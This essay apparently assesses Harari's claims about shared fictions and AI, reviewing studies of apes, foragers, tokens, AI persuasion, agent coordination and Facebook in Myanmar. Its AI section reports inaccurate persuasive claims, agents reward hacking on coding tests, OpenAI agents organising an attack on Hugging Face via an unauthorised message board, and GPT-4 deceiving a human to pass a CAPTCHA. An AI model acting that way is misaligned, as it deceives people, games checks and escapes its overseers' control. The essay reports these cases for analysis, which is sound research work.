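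Bonobos are not always peaceful either. In August 2024, a male and four females from the Kokoalongo group chased Rose, a female from the Ekalakala group, out of a fruiting tree and attacked her. Fifteen minutes later, a young Kokoalongo female was carrying Rose's 52-day-old infant. The infant died the next day in the care of the young female's mother. Gareta García, Fornof and colleagues (2026) call it the first documented death of its kind in the species in *A lethal incident during an intergroup encounter in bonobos*. They doubt that the bonobos meant to kill the infant, because nobody saw the attackers harm it and the older female seemed to be trying to nurse it.

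The bonobo study does not contradict Harari's claim that other apes cooperate only with individuals they know. The two communities spent a fifth of the study period together, so their members were hardly strangers. They also had only 31 adults between them, which makes 465 possible pairs, and a bonobo can learn from experience which of the other 30 are worth grooming. A city of 100,000, the size of ancient Teotihuacan, contains about five billion pairs. Nobody there could choose partners in the same way, so its inhabitants needed some other reason to trust each other.

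### How many people one person can know

Harari's limit of about 150 people comes from the anthropologist Robin Dunbar, who argued in the early 1990s that keeping track of relationships takes brainpower. Primate species with a relatively large neocortex, the outer part of the brain, tend to live in larger groups. Dunbar fitted a line to this relationship and extended it to the human neocortex to estimate the size of human groups.

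Lindenfors, Wartel and Lind (2021), in *‘Dunbar's number’ deconstructed*, repeated the exercise with more data and with statistical methods that account for the resemblance between related species. One family of methods gave average human group sizes between 69 and 109, and another gave 16 to 42. The uncertainty was much larger than these differences. The model they consider the best test of Dunbar's idea, based on 71 sets of primate data, gave an estimate of 69 people, with a 95 per cent interval from 4 to 292. Across all the main models, the intervals ran from 2 to 520. They also point out that the line predicts an average, not an upper limit.

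Dunbar defends the number with counts of people's relationships as well as evidence from brains. His 2020 review, *Structure and function in human and primate social networks*, brings together Christmas card lists, wedding guests, phone calls, emails and Facebook friends. The averages range from 78 to 250, with an overall mean of about 154. Lindenfors and colleagues' reanalysis does not address these counts, which may well describe how many people someone keeps up with. But a Christmas card list records only one custom, and the mean of such different measures cannot show that 151 people would be too many. The Ngogo chimpanzees, which have much smaller brains, lived as one group of around 200 for two decades.

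Foragers are a better guide to life before cities. *Hunter-Gatherer Inter-Band Interaction Rates* (Hill, Wood and colleagues, 2014) is based on interviews with the Ache of Paraguay and the Hadza of Tanzania about contacts between bands, the small groups that camp together. The Northern Ache numbered about 560 people in some 20 bands before peaceful contact with outsiders in the 1970s, and the Eastern Hadza numbered about 950 in 49 bands. For each of 1,201 pairs, interviewers named or showed a photograph of a randomly chosen adult of the interviewee's sex and asked whether the two had ever talked, shared meat, hunted together and so on. In 87 per cent of the Ache pairs and 26 per cent of the Hadza pairs, the person had shared meat with the interviewee.

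Small yearly chances of talking to someone add up over a long life. Two Ache adults had a 21.5 per cent chance of talking in any given year. If that chance stayed constant, there would be only about a 9 per cent chance that they had never talked after ten years. With calculations of this kind, Hill and colleagues estimated that an Ache man talked with 290 other men in his lifetime and a Hadza man with 427. Including women and children brings the total to about a thousand people. For a male chimpanzee, they estimated 21 other males, assuming a typical community with 11 adult males. Much of the gap comes from lifespan, because two Ache or Hadza who reach adulthood together can expect about 27 years before one of them dies, compared with six for two male chimpanzees.

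Hill and colleagues also found that ritual ties were generally associated with more contact than kinship was. When an Ache child was born, one person cut the umbilical cord, another washed the baby and another held it, and each took on a lasting role with duties of mutual support. Because these ties usually began at birth or puberty, adult friendship cannot have caused them. The Hadza result is harder to interpret because people have to be in the same camp to share a ritual, though the link remained after the team controlled for that. The Ache roles are good examples of intersubjective reality, and they seem to have led more people to help one another. The Ache evidence is limited because it relies on memories of events about 40 years old, and the effect was statistically clear for only five of the 13 kinds of contact.

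Foragers could also act together in large numbers. In *Large-scale cooperation in small-scale foraging societies* (2022), Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson collected cases of communal hunts, shared building works, warfare, alliances and trade among mobile foragers. Boyd had already argued in a book, reviewed in *The Cultural Evolution of Human Nature*, that large-scale cooperation between unrelated people has been common throughout human history. So there is no sharp change in cooperation at groups of 150 people for shared fictions to explain. Harari would do better to argue that customs and rituals gradually extended cooperation, first to hundreds of acquaintances and much later to millions of strangers.

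### Storytellers in Agta camps

The claim that stories help people cooperate is harder to test. The closest attempt is *Cooperation and the evolution of hunter-gatherer storytelling* (Smith, Schlaepfer and colleagues, 2017), a study of the Agta, foragers in the Philippines whose traditional beliefs include no moralising gods. Three elders told the researchers four stories, all of which encouraged cooperation or equality. In one, the sun and the moon fight over who should light the sky, find that they are equally strong, and agree to take a shift each. The researchers also classified 89 stories from seven forager societies, and around 70 per cent were about how people should behave towards each other.

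They then asked 297 people in 18 camps to name the best storytellers in their camp, as many as they liked. For each camp they averaged the share of people who named each member, and these averages ranged from 3 to 21 per cent. To measure cooperation, they had 290 adults play a game in private. Each player saw photographs of up to ten camp-mates and received one token per photograph. Each token was worth 125 grams of rice, about one meal. For every token, the player decided whether to keep the rice or give it to a particular camp-mate. On average, people kept 62.6 per cent of the rice.

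Camps with more acclaimed storytellers gave away more rice. Each extra percentage point in the storytelling measure was associated with giving away 2.2 percentage points more, after allowing for camp size, kinship and district. Across the whole range of camps, that would be a large difference of about 39 points, but the estimate is uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval of about 0.5 to 3.8 points of rice for each point of storytelling. Good storytellers also had about twice the odds of being chosen as a camp-mate, a stronger effect than a reputation for fishing, and had on average 0.53 more living children.

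Smith and colleagues say their evidence is largely correlational. People in friendly camps may have more time for stories, or may be more generous with praise when a researcher asks who tells them well. Camp stability could also explain the link between storytelling and cooperation. *Camp stability predicts patterns of hunter–gatherer cooperation* (Smith, Dyble and colleagues, 2016), from the same project, reported that reciprocal sharing was more common in camps whose membership changed less. The 2017 study partly addressed this by accounting for how often people met in 11 camps, and the link remained.

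Even a causal result would only partly support Harari. An average camp had 49 people, so the players were sharing rice with neighbours. The study's definition of storytelling also included jokes and true anecdotes, and a listener can learn from a fable about the sun and moon without believing it. Smith and colleagues think stories help by making norms public. Each person has to know that meat should be shared and that the others know it too. A story told to the whole camp gives people this shared knowledge even if nobody believes the story.

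### Worthless tokens among strangers

*Money and trust among strangers* (2013), by Gabriele Camera, Marco Casari and Maria Bigoni, addressed both strangers and causation with a laboratory experiment. In groups of two to 32 people, participants repeatedly met anonymous, changing partners and could help them at a cost to themselves. As a made-up example, if help costs the giver 5 coins and is worth 15 to the receiver, someone who gives help once and receives it once ends up 10 coins ahead. Someone who only receives help ends up 15 ahead, and the stranger who gave it cannot find them again to complain.

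A group could solve this without tokens if everyone helped until someone refused, and then stopped. In theory, that norm could support full cooperation in a group of any size. But cooperation declined as the groups grew, even though the gains from it and what people could observe of one another's behaviour stayed the same.

Other groups played with tokens that had no value in themselves. Participants began to give a token in return for help and to ask for one before helping. Cooperation then stayed stable as the groups grew. The tokens served in place of a reputation. A person who never helped anyone would run out of them, so a helper did not need to know anything else about a stranger.

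This strongly supports what Harari says about money, since the tokens let strangers cooperate where trust alone was failing. But nobody told the participants a story about the tokens, and they developed a convention rather than a myth. They had also used money all their lives, so the experiment cannot show how people who had never seen money would come to accept it. A story might matter more in that case. The largest groups had 32 people, fewer than an average Agta camp.

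## What studies of AI systems show

Harari argues that skill with words could give AI control of institutions. This requires that AI can persuade people, that AI systems can work together as large human organisations do, and that skill with words brings authority. Experiments have settled much of the question of persuasion. The evidence on joint work comes mostly from artificial games, and whether skill with words brings authority depends on particular cases and on the law.

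### How well AI persuades

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments so far on AI persuasion. In the UK, 76,977 adults rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100, had a conversation, and rated them again. In the treatment groups, one of 19 language models argued for a set position for about nine minutes. Across 707 issues, the average set-up of model, training and instructions moved opinion 9.4 points further than in a control group. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive set-up would move it by 15.9 points, or by 26.5 among people who disagreed at the start.

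Tailoring the argument to the person added less than half a point on average, despite widespread worry about it. Using ten times more computing power in training added about 1.6 points. Instructions mattered more. A model told to provide facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for one told only to be as persuasive as it could. Further training also mattered. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points.

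These gains in persuasion came with lower accuracy. Across all the conversations, 81 per cent of the models' claims were accurate. For the newer GPT-4o, the figure was 62 per cent when it was told to use information and 78 per cent when it was given other instructions. In the most persuasive set-ups, nearly 30 per cent of claims were inaccurate. The falsehoods do not seem to have helped, because a model told to make things up made more false claims without persuading more people.

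Hackenburg and colleagues found that prompting a model to tell stories persuaded people less than prompting it to use facts. A large number of specific claims persuaded people most. This conflicts with Harari's view that stories move people and that a simple falsehood tends to beat a complicated truth. But he is right that truth has no built-in advantage, since people were moved by claims they could not quickly check.

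Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, then compared AI with elite debaters and professional fundraisers. They recruited 56 debaters, including four world champions, let them choose the issues, and paid them to prepare. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI moved it by 4.6 points more. In a test with real money, the fundraisers persuaded people to give about 7p more of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, while the AI persuaded them to give about 21p more.

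The AI won mainly by writing more. It produced 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it lost its lead over debaters who had practised against it. So Harari's premise that AI uses words better than people is true of written argument, but the advantage seems to come from volume rather than eloquence.

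Most of the effect had worn off when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to a statistically undetectable 0.4. Belief in a shared fiction has to last longer than that. People who consult a chatbot every day might hear the same argument often enough to keep believing it, but a study of a single conversation cannot test this.

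Harari's argument also depends on words making people act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies, with 14,779 participants in total, in which AI models asked people to sign real petitions. Conversations with the AI raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second. The set-ups that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Opinions changed mainly among people who did not already support the petition, while the added signatures came mainly from people who did. Signing a petition takes a minute and carries no risk, so these results don't show that AI could persuade people to do something as demanding as joining an army.

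All of these studies paid people to complete the conversation. Outside a study, an AI first has to get someone's attention and keep it. Suspicion may make that harder. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that people were less persuaded when they knew that a chatbot intended to persuade them. Earlier work cited by Hackenburg and colleagues found no such reduction when a label said only that AI had written the message.

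The music streaming service Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. Yet these tracks account for only 1 to 3 per cent of streams, and up to 85 per cent of those streams were fraudulent in 2025, according to Wendel (2026), in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*. The share is low partly because Deezer keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations. Listeners do not reliably avoid AI tracks themselves. Wendel (2026), in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*, reports that nearly 57 per cent of the 53,000 people who joined from other services in October already had at least one AI track in their playlists, while 74 per cent of streaming users in a survey thought they had none. People can listen to a song without being persuaded of anything, so these figures are little guide to the effect of AI-written arguments, but they are evidence against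 the assumption that whoever produces most of the words or music will also have most of the audience.

### Groups of AI agents

Which side of the road to drive on is one of the simplest things a group can agree on, because neither side is better. In *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2025) tested whether language models can agree on such a choice without a leader. They randomly gave each agent one of two meaningless options. Then, one at a time, agents saw a list of everyone's current choices and chose again. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are out of date, but the mathematics is still useful.

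For almost every model, the probability that an agent picks the majority's option followed the same formula:

P = ½[tanh(βm) + 1]

Here m is the majority's lead as a share of the group, and β is the strength of the majority's pull. The function tanh rises in an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1. If 60 of 100 agents favour option A and 40 favour B, m is 0.2. With β = 2, the next agent picks A with a probability of about 69 per cent, which is more than A's current 60 per cent share, so the majority tends to grow. With β = 0.5, the probability is only about 55 per cent, and the majority tends to shrink back towards an even split. A majority tends to grow only if β is greater than 1.

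A growing majority does not always become unanimous. Even when all the others agree, an agent with β = 2 picks the other option about 1.8 per cent of the time. In a group of 50, that means about one dissenter at any moment, who may soon rejoin the majority. In a group of 1,000, it means about 18, who are very unlikely to all rejoin it at once. Larger groups therefore need a stronger pull towards the majority, roughly β = 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. For most models, though, β fell as the group grew, so each had a group size beyond which its agents could not all agree in a reasonable time.

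That limit was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had not reached its limit at 1,000 agents, the largest group tested. De Marzo and colleagues compare these figures with Dunbar's number and call the best models' coordination superhuman. The comparison is loose because Dunbar's number is about personal relationships, which these agents didn't have. The agents also had a complete list of everyone's opinions, which people in a city don't have.

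Itkin (2026), in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, examined when a simple formula can stand in for a society of language models, using De Marzo's game as one of eight test cases. The formula's accuracy depends heavily on what each agent can see. If all agents react to the same figure for the whole group, the error shrinks as the group grows, falling to a tenth when the group is 100 times larger. If agents see only their neighbours, the error can stay the same or increase. A limit measured with a complete list may therefore not apply when each agent sees only a small part of the group.

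Even newer models are limited by how many messages they can read. Sreedhar, Chari and colleagues (2026), in *The Inbox as a Coordination Primitive for LLM Agent Societies*, simulated societies of up to 16,000 agents. In one task, agents had to find others with a shared interest while receiving spam. Agents that read messages in order of arrival missed every request. When they first read messages whose senders had put down a refundable deposit, requesters found about 60 per cent of the agents they needed, in societies of both 1,000 and 16,000. The deposit worked much like the worthless tokens in Camera's experiment, because the reader did not have to know the sender. This fits Harari's account of bureaucracy better than his account of stories, since the improvement came from a rule about which messages to read first.

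Human groups still did better than groups of LLMs in a game where overreacting hurts the group. In *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026), each player submitted a number, and the group won when the numbers added up to a hidden target. Players could not talk. After each round they learned whether the total was too high or too low, and in half of the games they also learned by how much. If three players learn that their total is 30 too high and each subtracts 30, the new total is 60 too low.

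Model groups made this kind of mistake constantly, correcting 139 per cent of an error on average, while human groups corrected 77 per cent. When players were told the size of the error, human groups of 10 to 17 players needed about 11 rounds. Model groups needed between 11.6 and 15, the limit at which the game stopped. About a fifth of the people in these large groups kept the same number for a whole game, which left fewer players to coordinate, but no model did this. Some model groups beat the humans when players were told only "too high" or "too low". The study had only four groups of the largest size, and the models tested, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3, are well behind the best models of late 2026.

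None of these games gives a player a reason to cheat, so they leave out the free-rider problem. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents a reason to cheat. They received programming problems with one faulty test, and the rules forbade writing code just to pass it. Only 7 per cent of agents working alone broke the rule. In teams, 33 per cent broke it in the first round, before there was any teammate's work to copy. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When lone agents received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated.

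The instructions therefore caused the first wave of cheating, but Vaid also presents evidence that cheating spreads from one agent to another. From the second round on, every agent could open a shared file of its teammates' submitted code. The file labelled all code that passed the tests as accepted, including cheats. Successful free riders pose the same difficulty for Henrich's theory. AI agents have had only a few years to weed out such habits, whereas human groups had many generations of competition.

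Agents have also coordinated when nobody intended them to. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) confirmed that in 2026, OpenAI agents used an unauthorised message board to organise an attack on the AI company Hugging Face over several days.

### Facebook in Myanmar

Harari believes algorithms have already helped shape events on a national scale, and his example is Myanmar. In 2017 the country's military committed widespread violence against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority. Marzuki Darusman, who chaired the UN's fact-finding mission, told reporters that social media had played a "determining role", and that in Myanmar social media meant Facebook, according to Reuters' *U.N. Investigators Cite Facebook Role in Myanmar Crisis* (2018). The mission's own finding was a little milder, calling the role of social media "significant", according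 to Radio Free Asia's *Facebook contributed to abuses against Myanmar’s Rohingya*.

Amnesty International concluded in 2022 that Facebook's algorithms had "proactively amplified" posts that incited violence, so Meta, Facebook's parent company, had done more than respond too slowly to them. This supports Harari's point that an algorithm differs from a printing press, since Facebook's software selected which posts people would see.

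But people made most of the decisions that mattered. The Hill's *Facebook amplified hate before Rohingya massacre* reports Amnesty's finding that accounts linked to the military and to radical Buddhist nationalists had flooded the site with anti-Muslim posts. Amnesty says Meta knew its algorithms were spreading hatred and failed to act. Meta admitted in 2018 that it had not done enough, though Fortune (2022) describes its moderators as still working against algorithms designed to promote "engaging" content. Meta had chosen to promote such content because engagement brings in money.

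Harari is right that no executive asked for outrage, but an executive who learns what the software is doing and leaves it running has still made a decision. The UN mission called for prosecutors to investigate senior military officials, who had commanded the violence. Amnesty described the posts as fuel on "the fire of long-standing discrimination", and neither body's findings show how much of the violence would have happened if Facebook had listed posts by date. The case is good evidence that an algorithm can make a conflict worse, but not that one can take control of a country away from people.

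### Agents or cultural technologies

Harari would answer that Facebook's software was primitive and that newer systems act on their own. *Review of “Nexus”* (Konch, 2025) mentions one of Harari's examples, in which GPT-4 deceived a human to get past a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep bots out of websites.

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans argue that language models should be understood not as agents but as technologies like writing, markets and bureaucracies, which let people use knowledge that others have gathered. A market price condenses what millions of buyers and sellers know, and it can ruin someone even though the market has no plan. On this view, the important questions about AI are who gains or loses from it and how societies should regulate it.

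The persuasion experiments fit this view well. The models won by delivering large amounts of information that humans had written, in support of positions the researchers had assigned. Hackenburg and colleagues expect that this persuasive power may go to rich organisations that can buy the best systems. If everyone can buy them, it may go to the companies that build them, because those companies decide what their models argue for. In both cases, a small number of people would gain the power.

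The comparison with markets works less well for AI agents, because agents can give one another jobs, whereas a market price only influences what people do. *The Hermon Moment* (Grinbaum, 2026) examines the message board from the OpenAI incident as a small social order. The agents developed conventions for claiming resources and for telling one another to stop. Some became coordinators and handed out tasks, and when a coordinator disappeared, others took over its work. Some agents treated the group's expectations as a reason to accept setbacks to their own assigned task.

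This is closer to Harari's flexible large-scale cooperation than anything in the ape studies. The roles on the message board lasted longer than the individuals that filled them, unlike those among the Ngogo chimpanzees. Farrell and colleagues still have a point about where the roles came from, since Grinbaum notes that the agents had learned words such as "veto", "owner" and "commitment" from human writing. He also distinguishes authority from legitimacy. The board had authority because agents treated its instructions as reasons to act, but nobody had given it the right to issue them, and it had no fixed membership or procedure through which anyone could hold it responsible.

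### From words to control

The same distinction shows a gap in Harari's argument that AI will take over whatever consists of words. An AI could write a court judgment identical to a judge's, but only the judge's would send anyone to prison. The police enforce the judge's ruling, most people accept it because they expect others to, and the judge has the legal authority to decide. An AI does not gain enforcement, acceptance or legal authority by writing better.

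No major legal system currently recognises an AI as a legal person, the status that Harari asked about at Davos. Idaho and Utah passed laws against granting it, in 2022 and 2024 respectively. When the computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to patent inventions listing his AI as the inventor, a US appeals court in 2022 and the UK Supreme Court in 2023 ruled that an inventor has to be human. An AI can draft a contract, but the parties to it are people or companies. Legislators could choose to grant AI this status, as they once did for companies.

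Deezer is a small example of why that kind of entitlement matters. On some days, about half of the music delivered to the service is AI-generated, but the company decides what to recommend and which streams earn royalties. The same goes for Harari's example of Judaism. An AI may know the texts better than any rabbi, but a congregation can still insist on a human rabbi.

So the fact that something consists of words doesn't imply that AI will take it over. Harari's example of an investor with two advisers suggests a better argument for the same conclusion, in which the people entitled to decide keep their posts and follow the AI's advice. The law does little to prevent this, since a company's human directors can sign whatever an AI recommends. For example, an official who had to approve 200 AI-drafted benefit decisions in an eight-hour day would have less than two and a half minutes for each,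 so she would probably read the summary and sign. Only she would be entitled to decide, and she could refuse, but unless her employer gave her time to check the files, the AI would have made most of the decisions.
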